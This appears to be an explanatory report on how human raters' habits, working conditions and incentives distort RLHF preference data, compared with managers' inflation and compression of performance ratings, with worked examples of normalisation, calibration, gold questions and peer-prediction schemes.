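### When working conditions change a rater's standard

So far, each rater has had one standard. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could change it. Their hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, perhaps after reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user straight away. Like a bias against long answers, such a shift would survive comparisons. If it affects a fraction f of the comparisons, and changes the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ in each of those, then:

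observed probability = usual probability + f × δ

With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% in favour of the comforting answer. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this exactly gives that answer a reward 0.12 higher than the other. Policy training with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of producing it over the other answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and test comparisons from the same workforce would not reveal it.

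Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no results. Testing the most direct of their five predictions, that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, requires records that companies keep private. Their planned pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training, to test whether their measures of a comforting style are reliable and detect differences between the versions. As they acknowledge, the pilot could not show that the raters' state caused those differences. The existing evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

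### Repeated items and questions with agreed answers

A developer needs more than ordinary scores to tell how much of a rater's offset comes from habit and how much from a different standard. The cheapest addition is to have raters score some items again, which measures how much of a score is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same participant gave an identical prompt and answer scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

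Asking a rater to score the same answer several times can show that they have no settled opinion or that their scores have drifted. If Hugo scores an answer 70, then 68, then 71, chance is unlikely to explain his high scores, but either a steady habit or a steady standard could. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a rater may read the criterion differently, which repeated scores can't detect either. For example, one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

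Questions with agreed answers, like those Benjamin and colleagues used, can isolate a rater's scoring habit because they leave no room for different standards. A developer might show a half-shaded bar and ask how full it is on the same 0–100 slider. If Hugo says 65, he has a habit of choosing high numbers. If he says 50, he may still have that habit when he judges harm. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish between scale use common to all questions and scale use specific to one subject, and a question about a bar can measure only the first.

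It would be better to check raters against facts about the subject. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of comparing what people say about voting with public records, and what they say about their health with medical tests. A developer can check ratings of code in a similar way by running it, but there is no such test for how offensive a joke is. Gold questions are not a substitute. If an employer decides that a joke deserves a 30 and Hugo gives it a 55, we learn only that he differs from the employer, perhaps because he has a stricter standard.

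### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary case that everyone rates on the same scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method for surveys in which people assess themselves. To show why it is needed, they quote the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of two Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with low longevity and poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest. Anyone who took these reports at face value would conclude that people in Bihar were healthier.

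In one of King and colleagues' examples, respondents rate how much influence they have over the government, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rate imaginary people on the same scale. Moses lacks clean water, can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Alison also lacks clean water, but she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who seems likely to win. If one respondent says Moses has "some say" and another says he has "no say at all", they are using the categories differently, because Moses's situation is the same for both. The researchers use these differences to adjust the respondents' ratings of themselves.

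A developer could try the same with harm. One vignette might describe a chatbot that gave the wrong opening time for a shop and cost the user a bus fare. Suppose the pool's average score for a set of such vignettes is 30, while Farid averages 25, Grace 45 and Hugo 40. Subtracting 30 gives each rater's habit:

| Rater | Original score | Usual offset | Habit, from vignettes | Difference in standard | Score corrected for habit only |
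|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 45 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 50 |
| Grace | 60 | +15 | +15 | 0 | 45 |
| Hugo | 70 | +25 | +10 | +15 | 60 |

Grace's high scores come from habit, but more than half of Hugo's offset comes from a stricter standard. The answer now gets one vote for "harmful", compared with two before any correction and none after full correction.

The method rests on two assumptions. King and colleagues call the first response consistency: people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for what the researcher wants to measure. This assumption would fail if Hugo took real answers seriously but clicked quickly through invented ones. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised a test of it for health surveys in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked people to describe and rate their own health, and in a later interview showed them vignettes that actually described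 them. Someone who uses the scale consistently should give both the same rating. A developer could likewise turn an answer that a rater has already scored into a vignette.

The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of harm in a vignette, apart from random error. This is a serious difficulty for safety ratings, because if Hugo thinks misleading a customer is more harmful than other people do, the method will treat his standard as a scoring habit and remove it. Checking that raters rank the vignettes in the same order isn't enough, since someone who is equally strict about all of them would still rank them as everyone else does. Vignettes are therefore most useful when they describe concrete events whose seriousness few people dispute, and may be least useful on contested topics, where developers most need them. Even in health surveys, some tests have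 rejected both assumptions.

Putting an example at each end of the scale, as PluriHarms did, is a simpler precaution. King and colleagues say that labelled endpoints help but often aren't enough. Raters who agree about what deserves 0 and what deserves 100 can still disagree about what a 60 means. King and colleagues tested vignettes on surveys, so using them to score AI outputs, as described here, is an extrapolation.

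### Written reasons

Raters' written reasons can explain differences that their scores alone cannot. Suppose the answer in the example gives the dose of a medicine. If Farid and Grace both write that it omits a warning but is otherwise fine, yet score it 45 and 60, they probably share a standard and use the scale differently. If Hugo writes that a chatbot should never give doses, he has a stricter standard. If he writes that the answer is rude, he may have misunderstood what "harm" was meant to cover, in which case the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of adjusting his score. For datasets where quality is especially important, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters to find out how they understand the criteria.

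Raters' reasons are slow to collect and hard to convert into points. Raters may also choose a score first and justify it afterwards. Like the other methods, asking for reasons reveals little about raters who misreport on purpose.

Even if the developer could perfectly separate each rater's scoring habits from their standards, they would still have to decide how to settle disagreements, because the ratings can't show which rule is right. After the correction for habit, Hugo still considers the answer harmful and the other two raters don't. The chatbot may give the answer if the majority decides, but not if one serious objection is enough to block it.

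## Why do managers inflate or compress their ratings of staff?

Some raters deliberately give a score that differs from their own judgement. The best-documented cases come from workplaces, where managers score their staff once or twice a year and firms use the scores to decide pay and promotion. Unlike most people paid to score chatbot answers, a manager knows the person being rated, usually has to tell them their score, and depends on their effort over the next year. Senior managers also judge the manager partly by the team's results.

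The blog post *Lake Wobegon on the Job* quotes figures from a company with extremely lenient managers. They rated 95% of 2,841 employees "Good" or "Superior" and only 1.2% "Satisfactory", and gave nobody either of the two lowest grades.

### Why an honest score can be costly

Most employees expect a high score. In a survey quoted in the same post, 58% of clerical and technical workers placed their own performance in the top 10% for similar jobs, and only about 1% placed it below the median. About half the staff in an ordinary workforce are below the median, so an accurate score will disappoint nearly all of them.

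An employee disappointed by a low score may argue, work less hard or leave, and then the team's results suffer. The score may also reflect badly on the manager, who was supposed to train and supervise them. An inflated score does the manager much less harm, because the firm pays for an undeserved bonus or promotion. In Emory Business' *Performance ratings is calibration the answer* (2018), the accounting researcher Karen Sedatole explains that supervisors fear rating someone too low more than rating them too high, and may also inflate scores out of loyalty or sympathy.

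Even a manager who wants to be fair may hesitate to give a low score. *An Analysis of the Political Considerations That Influence the Performance Appraisal Process* (Jantz, 2003) retells the case of a young general manager whose division beat its sales target by $3 million and raised pretax profit by 150%, but who failed to diversify his customer base, one of his most important goals. A harsh score for that failure could have hurt both him and the company.

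Economists describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and concern for the worker. *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (2022) tests a standard model of this kind. In a simple version, the manager chooses the rating that maximises:

b × rating − (a/2) × (rating − believed performance)²

Here b is what the manager gains from each extra point, including any pleasure in seeing the employee do well, and a is how much the manager minds being inaccurate. The best choice is:

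rating = believed performance + b/a

If the weight a manager puts on accuracy (a) equals the weight they put on benefiting the employee (b), the manager adds one point to every score. Tying a bonus to the rating raises b, because each point then does more for the employee, so leniency increases. Paying the manager for accuracy should reduce leniency by raising a.

The 2022 experiment used people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some did a task that required effort, while others acted as supervisors, who saw samples of the work and rated it. The supervisors were more lenient and less accurate when the workers' pay depended on the ratings. Unlike real managers, they did not depend on the workers' future effort, so wanting to help someone earn more may be enough to cause some leniency.

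### Why managers compress their ratings

Managers see only part of what their staff do. If they have seen little of someone's work, the sensible estimate of that person's performance is close to the usual level for the job:

believed performance = usual level + w × (observed performance − usual level)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount of work the manager has seen. This is shrinkage again, done in the manager's head. Suppose the usual level is 4 on a 7-point scale, w is 0.5, and the manager adds one point for leniency. An employee whose observed work deserves a 6 gets a 6, and one whose observed work deserves a 2 gets a 4. Shrinkage has cut the gap from 4 points to 2. The added point, which is the only dishonest part, raises both ratings equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

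Managers have reasons to compress scores even when they know who is better. A manager who gives everyone on a team a 5 doesn't have to explain to the others why one person scored higher. Leniency can also compress scores, because the scale has a maximum. If a manager adds 2 points to scores of 3, 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale, all three become 5, and no later correction can recover the differences.

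*The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that managers were more lenient and bunched their ratings more both when information was costly to gather and when they had strong relationships with their employees. The model predicts that poor information causes compression and close relationships cause leniency, but it doesn't explain why poor information also made managers more lenient. One possible reason is that a low score is hard to defend without evidence.

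*The role of performance appraisals in motivating employees* reports that Bol found leniency improved employees' later performance on average, while compression (centrality) harmed it. A generous score may encourage people, whereas a strong employee who gets the same score as everyone else has less reason to keep trying. A firm that mainly wants ratings to motivate staff may therefore have little reason to remove leniency, but one that wants to compare staff who work for different managers has to address both biases.

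### Deliberate distortion, up and down

In 1987, Longenecker, Sims and Gioia published the best-known evidence that managers knowingly distort scores. As Jantz describes their study, they interviewed executives from large organisations who had, on average, more than 20 years of work experience and 13 years as managers. They counted a point as a finding only if at least 72% of the executives raised it. The executives typically believed they had good reasons to change ratings and the discretion to do so. They cared more about using appraisals to reward and motivate people than about accuracy.

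These interviews give managers' reasons for distorting ratings but can't show how often they do it, or by how many points. Jantz followed them up with a questionnaire for about 40 supervisors from each of three groups: small, medium and large organisations. The groups did not differ significantly in the distortions they reported, though samples of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

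The interviews also covered deflation, and Jantz's questionnaire has a section on lowering ratings to teach an employee a lesson. A manager might lower a rating to shock a capable person into working harder, or to build a written record before dismissing someone. In the model, b is negative in these cases because the manager gains from a lower score.

The same manager may inflate one person's score and deflate another's. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) summarises experiments by Wang, Wong and Kwong that compared raters who aimed for harmony, fairness or motivation with a control group who aimed to identify strengths and weaknesses. The raters' goals changed their scores, and the changes depended on how well the person being rated had performed. A single offset can't describe such a rater, because raising the weakest employee's score by 2 points and lowering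 the strongest's by 2 gives an average offset of zero.

Personal ties can also distort ratings. In experiments, Brandts (2015) found that managers were biased in favour of employees they had hired and against those they had explicitly chosen not to hire. Employees the manager had not selected shared these biases, so asking colleagues for a second opinion might not remove them.

Colleagues may also trade good ratings. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where some employees rated each other at the same time, and found that these mutual ratings were higher on average than one-sided ones. But these pairs may also have thought better of each other, since mutual ratings were more common between people who were demographically similar, worked close together in the organisation, or had strong incentives to cooperate.

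Some inflation is unintentional. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* reports six studies with 1,954 participants, at least one of which used real appraisals. Managers overestimated how accurately employees understood their feedback, especially when it was negative. A manager may therefore think they have delivered bad news when the employee has heard something much milder.

### How much of a rating depends on who gives it?

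Raters still differ when no bonus is at stake. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings that firms had collected to help managers develop. Seven people rated each manager on three aspects of performance, in two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. In both samples, the individual rater's tendencies explained more than half of the variance in ratings, far more than the manager's performance did.

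This doesn't mean that severity accounts for more than half. The researchers counted as a rater's tendencies anything that rater's scores for a manager had in common with each other but not with other raters' scores. This includes severity, but also halo and anything the manager did that only that rater saw. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* makes the related objection that differences between groups of raters, such as bosses and subordinates, may come from different and perhaps equally valid views of the same person's work.

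In *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2020) followed careers at a Scandinavian service firm and found that supervisors gave very different ratings to employees of similar quality. According to an earlier summary of the research, *Supervisors and performance systems*, an employee whose supervisor was one standard deviation more generous than average was 32% more likely to be rated "commendable" or "outstanding".

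A supervisor who gives high ratings may be lenient, or may be a good manager whose staff perform better. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that differences in managerial ability explain at least part of the variation in ratings between supervisors. Any correction that gives all managers the same average rating will therefore penalise people who work for better managers.

### Subtracting the manager's mean

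The simplest correction is centring. Suppose a manager would honestly give five employees 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a 7-point scale. The table shows their centred scores if the manager reports these scores, adds 2 points to everyone's, or adds 2 points only to Iris's.

| Employee | Honest score | Centred | 2 points added to everyone | Centred | 2 points added to Iris | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
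| Iris | 3 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 | +0.6 |
| Jack | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Kim | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Leo | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Mia | 5 | +1 | 7 | +1 | 5 | +0.6 |

Adding 2 points to everyone's rating leaves the centred scores unchanged, so a manager who knows about the correction has no reason to do it. But adding 2 points to Iris's rating alone raises the team's mean by 0.4, so her centred score rises by 1.6 and everyone else's falls by 0.4. This moves her from last place to a tie with Mia. In general, adding d points to one person's rating in a team of n raises that person's centred score by d × (1 − 1/n) and lowers each colleague's by d/n. In a team of 50, Iris would gain 1.96 points and each colleague would lose only 0.04, which they would hardly notice.

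Centring therefore stops managers from being generous to the whole team but still lets them favour individuals. It may even make favouritism more tempting, because a manager can now help someone only at the expense of the others. Z-scoring has the same weakness. It would also undo most deliberate compression, but it is unreliable for a team as small as five.

### Forced distributions

A forced distribution fixes the share of staff in each grade, for example 20% at the top, 60% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. This prevents managers from inflating everyone's ratings and limits compression, but it assumes every group has the same mix of good and poor performers.

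Small teams rarely do. Suppose 20% of a firm's employees perform poorly and chance alone decides which team they are in. The probability that a team of five has exactly one poor performer is:

5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41

A rule that each team must put one person in the bottom grade is therefore right for 41% of teams. Another 33% have no poor performer, so the manager has to give someone an undeserved low score. The remaining 26% have at least two, so at least one of them avoids the bottom grade. A quota fits larger pools better. Among 50 employees, the expected number of poor performers is ten, and the actual number is typically within about three of that.

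Large pools don't help if some managers get better work out of their staff, which the Scandinavian evidence suggests they do. Managers can also meet the quota in ways that make the grade less informative. They might rotate the bottom grade among their staff, give it to whoever is least likely to complain, or keep a weak employee on the team to receive it. Employees may also become less willing to help one another, because a colleague's better grade can lower their own.

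### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, managers compare and adjust their ratings before these become final. They can allow for circumstances that a formula would miss, such as a team that really did have an outstanding year. Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, provided the first empirical evidence of what these meetings do. They studied the internal audit department of a multinational company for three years. According to Emory Business, the data covered more than 1,300 ratings of over 680 employees by 110 supervisors, reviewed by 12 committees.

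*Employee appraisals and the calibration process*, in Strategic Finance, reports that calibration committees changed about a quarter of supervisors' ratings, and that about 80% of those changes were downward. The committees tended to lower ratings from generous supervisors and raise those from harsh ones, which made supervisors' averages more alike. They were less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy, whose work the supervisor knew much better than they did.

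The final ratings were also more compressed. Suppose a harsh supervisor gives three people 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one gives three others 3, 4 and 5. If the committee lowers only the 5 to a 4, the gap between the supervisors' averages falls from 1 point to 0.67, but the lenient supervisor's best employee now ties with the second best. Subtracting 1 point from each of the lenient supervisor's ratings would have closed the gap and kept the order. Bol found that centrality harms later performance, so the compression could be a serious problem.

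When a committee had lowered someone's rating, the supervisor generally gave that person a lower rating the next time, and a higher one if the committee had raised it. Demeré and colleagues interpret this as supervisors learning what the organisation expects. Supervisors may have learned a better standard, or only which ratings the committee would accept. It's hard to tell which without an independent measure of performance.

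The company also surveyed its employees. High performers tended to find the system fair, and low performers tended to find it unfair. The company took this as a sign that the system was working, since it wanted to keep its best people. But if it used the ratings to identify high performers, the survey may show only that people like a system that rates them highly.

Who sits on the committee matters too. In the audit department, committee members were generally one level above the supervisors. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* (Bol, de Aguiar and Lill, 2019) examines meetings of supervisors at the same level and emphasises the conflict of interest in calibration. A supervisor may want consistent standards for the firm but high ratings for their own staff. Supervisors who expect their colleagues to lower a rating by a point can add a point beforehand, and those who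 argue well may keep ratings that quieter colleagues would lose.

Firms can also change what managers gain from distorting scores. In *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (2020), Grabner, Kunneke and Moers analysed several years of data from a professional service firm with calibration committees. Supervisors who strategically inflated their staff's ratings received lower ratings themselves, while those whose ratings distinguished more clearly between employees were more likely to be promoted.

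## What do paid raters gain or lose by the scores they give, and how does that differ from managers?

A manager's score affects the pay and career of someone the manager works with. A person paid to score chatbot answers has no colleague to protect, because a model wrote the answer. But the way an employer pays and checks raters can give them other reasons to report a score they don't believe.

### How companies pay, check and dismiss raters

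Most public information about paid rating work comes from journalists, unions and anonymous workers. It shows that certain practices exist, but not how common they are.

Pay varies widely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a writer who found the data company Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. HR Grapevine (2025), relaying a WIRED investigation, reports that people rating Google's AI products earned $28 to $32 an hour if the contractor GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through subcontractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median of $15 an hour, but it covers other data work as well as rating and may have attracted people with complaints.

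Many raters also wait for tasks without pay. In the same survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting, and only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. If someone earns the median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid, they make about $11.80 for each hour at the computer.

Some platforms pay by the task, and SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that their workers are paid only if the client approves the work. Hourly pay can come with a time limit. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a worker called Victoria describes a client that cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a report in which a Google rater's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses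 of about 500 words each.

Employers check raters in several ways. Katya had to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed what she produced. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes inspection by an expert, such as a manager or a senior rater, as the usual method in industry, and also lists gold questions and statistics on rater agreement. Workers don't always know what standard they have to meet. *Breaking Even April 15* (Breaking Even This Week, 2026), a newsletter that tallies Reddit posts, mentions people with a score of 4.50 whom the platform Outlier removed "for quality reasons". This is weak evidence, but it fits Bianet's account of workers who feared that one poorly rated task would end their contracts.

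Raters can also lose work for reasons unrelated to how well they do it. Goreja (2025), also relaying WIRED, reports that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. One of them asked why and was told only that the project was ramping down. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast these conditions with large testing companies, where many raters are highly trained and score exams as a career. They cite research that found few large rater effects among such raters. A rater who may lose the project next week has less reason to master a long scoring guide, though no study seems to have measured how job security affects ratings of AI outputs.

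### Rater and manager, point by point

| | Manager | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to what is scored | Knows the employee and needs their effort next year | Usually none, since a model wrote the answer |
| Who sees the score | The employee and senior managers | Reviewers and the client |
| Who bears its consequences | The employee, and the manager if the employee leaves or works less hard | Mainly the developer and future users |
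| What others judge the scorer on | The team's results | Speed, gold questions, agreement, reviewers' opinions |
| Whether the scorer can anticipate a correction | Often, because calibration meetings and quotas are known in advance | Seldom for normalisation, but often for checks on quality |

The comparison suggests that paid raters lack the manager's main reason for leniency. The scorer's gain from each extra point, b in the earlier model of leniency, should be close to zero for a rater. This is an inference, because no study has compared managers with paid raters of AI outputs. The closest evidence is the earlier Mechanical Turk experiment, in which leniency rose once workers' pay depended on the ratings.

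Raters can be lenient even when they have no stake in the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that OpenAI's summary data may contain many 7s because the summaries were good or because the raters couldn't tell the levels apart. Haste could also produce many 7s. If a platform requires a written explanation only for low scores, a 7 is the quickest score to give.

Paying raters by the task rewards them for working fast. At $5 a task, a rater who takes half an hour per task earns $10 an hour, and one who takes ten minutes earns $30. A strict time limit also makes raters rush if careful reading takes longer than the limit. They then have to judge by features visible at a glance, such as length, layout or a confident tone, and a reward model trained on their scores would learn to value the same features.

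Normalisation should suit paid raters better than managers. Centring a manager's scores doesn't stop them favouring one employee, but a rater gains nothing by favouring one answer over another. A rater's severity is more likely to be a steady habit, which an offset can describe. Workers who review other raters are closer to managers and may be lenient for the same reasons, because a low score from them could lead to someone losing their job.

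### Why payment for agreement turns a 2 into a 4

Suppose a company pays a rater a 50-cent bonus whenever their score matches another randomly chosen rater's score. The rater thinks an answer deserves a 2, perhaps because they noticed a false claim, but expects 70% of the others to give it a 4 and 30% a 2.

| Score reported | Chance of a match | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15 cents |
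| 4 | 70% | 35 cents |

The rater more than doubles their expected bonus by reporting a 4. Dismissing raters who often disagree with the majority creates the same incentive even when there is no bonus.

An agreement check that tolerates small differences between raters can reward central scores. Suppose a rater using a 7-point scale passes if their score is within 2 points of another rater's, and they think the other rater is equally likely to give a 2 or a 6. They expect to pass half the time if they give a 2 or a 6, but every time if they give a 4. A rater who has barely read the answer will be especially unsure what others will say, so rushed raters may be more likely to give central scores.

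The data also looks better when raters report the score they expect most others to give. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of two kinds of answer. 70% of raters think the first kind deserves a 4 and 30% think it deserves a 2, and the shares are reversed for the second kind.

| | Honest scores | Everyone reports the expected majority |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the first kind | 3.4 | 4 |
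| Average for the second kind | 2.6 | 2 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 58% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 1 |

Alpha rises from 0.16 to 1, although no rater has changed their mind. The gap between the two kinds of answer grows from 0.8 points to 2, and the scores no longer show that 30% of raters disagreed. If only those raters spotted a factual error, the reward model gets no training signal about it.

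Normalisation can't recover the honest scores. Suppose a rater thinks answer X deserves a 2 and answer Y a 4, but reports the reverse to match the majority. Both pairs of scores have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, so centring and z-scoring adjust both in the same way. The many-facet Rasch model can't recover the honest scores either, because the rater's severity would look average and the reported scores would fit the model's predictions well. Normalisation corrects habits that affect all of a rater's scores, whereas this distortion depends on how the rater expects others to score each answer.

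It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Companies use agreement to check raters, but no study appears to have compared how people rate AI outputs when their pay depends on agreement and when it doesn't.

### Gold questions

A company can check raters' answers against accepted ones, using "gold questions", instead of against one another's. Raters then gain by guessing the majority answer only when the majority is right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for gold questions about preferences. The correct choice must be nearly certain, since otherwise a careful rater with a different opinion would fail. The questions must also resemble the rest of the work, so that raters can't recognise them and make an effort only on those.

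To find such questions, they ran pairs of answers through an existing reward model and kept those on which it was most certain:

certainty = 2 × |probability that A is preferred − 0.5|

On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model's choice matched the recorded choice in more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then check the selection.

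Ninety people recruited through Prolific took part in a test of the idea. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus of half the base payment. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining pairs.

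| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better and worse raters by 11.1 points, and the others by 7. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, that difference could be chance. Everybody could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful. The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, which makes them easier than much of the work companies pay for.

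Two gold questions are too few to judge a rater, since someone who clicks at random passes both 25% of the time. With ten, the chance of passing them all falls to 0.1%. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions or up to a hundred, partly because raters who work together can learn to recognise a small set.

Gold questions must be obvious to be fair, so even a good set misses raters who answer the obvious questions carefully and guess what the majority will say on the difficult ones. If a company chooses the questions with a reward model that wrongly favours long answers, some of the model's most confident preferences may be wrong, and the company would then penalise raters for choosing the better answer. Expert review should catch some of these cases, unless the experts share the bias.

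### Checks without an accepted answer

When there is no accepted answer, a company can compare a rater with an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* explains why this works poorly for preferences. Its model assumes that a rater considers a fraction η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If the expert's opinions vary in the same way as those of people in general, this is how often each kind of rater agrees with the expert:

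| Share of people who prefer answer A | Always careful (η = 1) | Always flips a coin (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |

When people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a careful rater looks almost the same as someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks a company would need on four preference datasets, using preference models to stand in for public opinion. On three of them, even an ideal inspector who knew what share of people preferred each answer would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. If raters judge 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to repeat a large part of the work. Liu and colleagues note that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the rating.

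Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. If a careful rater changes their mind on 5% of repeated pairs, the chance of a consistent choice is:

P(same choice twice) = 0.5 + 0.45 × η

A rater who is always careful makes the same choice on a repeated comparison 95% of the time, and one who chooses at random does so 50% of the time, whether or not the rest of the public agrees with them. Raters therefore have no reason to guess what the majority would choose. But the method works only if careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one, and so would a rater who remembers their first choice and repeats it.

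The paper then examines how pay should depend on the checks. Under a bonus contract, a rater receives a fixed extra sum for reaching a threshold. If the bonus requires 35 consistent choices out of 40, a rater who expects to make 39 can take a little less care and still expect the bonus. Under a linear contract, pay rises with every check passed, so extra care always earns something.

Liu and colleagues measure each contract by how much the company loses compared with an ideal world in which it could observe η directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to:

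bonus contract: 1/√(n × log n)

linear contract: 1/n

Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss by a little more than half with a bonus and by three quarters with linear pay. These results assume that raters dislike risk, that care becomes steadily more tiring, and that the company knows enough about both to predict how raters will respond. Nobody was paid under either contract in the paper. The model also doesn't cover time limits that make careful work impossible, in which case better checks don't help.

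### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well their report predicts someone else's. It is designed for questions without an accepted answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites work from as early as 2005 on contracts that compare raters this way. The method relies on a rater's own opinion being evidence about what others think. Someone who sees a flaw should expect others to be somewhat more likely to see it, even if most people will miss it.

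Suppose two thirds of answers are sound and one third contain a subtle flaw. Of careful raters, 90% think a sound answer deserves a 4, and 60% think a flawed one does. In both cases, the rest think the answer deserves a 2. By Bayes' rule, a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 2 should expect the next rater to give it a 4 with probability 0.70, while a rater who thinks it deserves a 4 should put that probability at 0.825.

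The company turns each report into the matching forecast and pays:

payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the next rater gives a 4 and 0 if they give a 2. Here is the expected payment in dollars when the next rater is honest:

| Rater's real opinion | Reports 2 (forecast 0.70) | Reports 4 (forecast 0.825) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.856 |

Raters now earn more by reporting honestly in both cases, although 70% of others will still disagree with the rater who reports a 2. But they gain less than 2 cents per dollar from honesty, which may be too little to justify the effort of forming an opinion. Larger payments would increase that gain.

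The scheme assumes that the company knows how raters' opinions are related, that raters hold the same beliefs about this, and that other raters are honest. The last assumption is the weakest. If everybody reports a 4 without reading, each receives about $0.97, but if everybody is honest, the average is $0.84. A common fix is to count how often two raters' scores match on the same answer and subtract how often they match on different answers. Raters who always report a 4 then earn nothing. But if they all give a 4 to long answers and a 2 to short ones, their scores always match on the same answer and match much less often on different ones, so the company pays them well for scores that reflect only length.

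### When raters do have a stake

Some people who judge AI outputs care about the result, most commonly users rating their own assistant. In PRISM, the model with the highest score continued the conversation, so participants had a small stake in their scores. This gave them good reason to score their favourite highest, but no reason to report honestly how much better it was. If an assistant learns from its user's feedback over time, the user may exaggerate to make it change faster. No study seems to have measured whether users do this.

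Other people may want to steer a model that everyone uses, for example towards their political views. If the final score is an average, they can pull it closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose five raters think an answer deserves 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 out of 100, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to the one they think is right.

| The fifth rater reports | Average | Median |
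|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | 44 | 40 |
| 100 | 48 | 40 |
| 0 | 28 | 30 |

The fifth rater moves the average 4 points towards 80 by reporting 100. Without an upper limit, a report of 260 would bring it to 80. The median stays at 40 for any report above 40, and a report below 40 can only move it further from 80. Comparisons have no numbers to inflate, but a rater can exaggerate by treating close calls as clear. Honestly choosing A over B 70% of the time implies a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.85, while always choosing A pushes the estimate much higher.

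In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters, two possible answers and two features, labelled detail and warmth here for clarity. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth.

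| | Detail | Warmth | Combined value, honest reports | Combined value if the first rater claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

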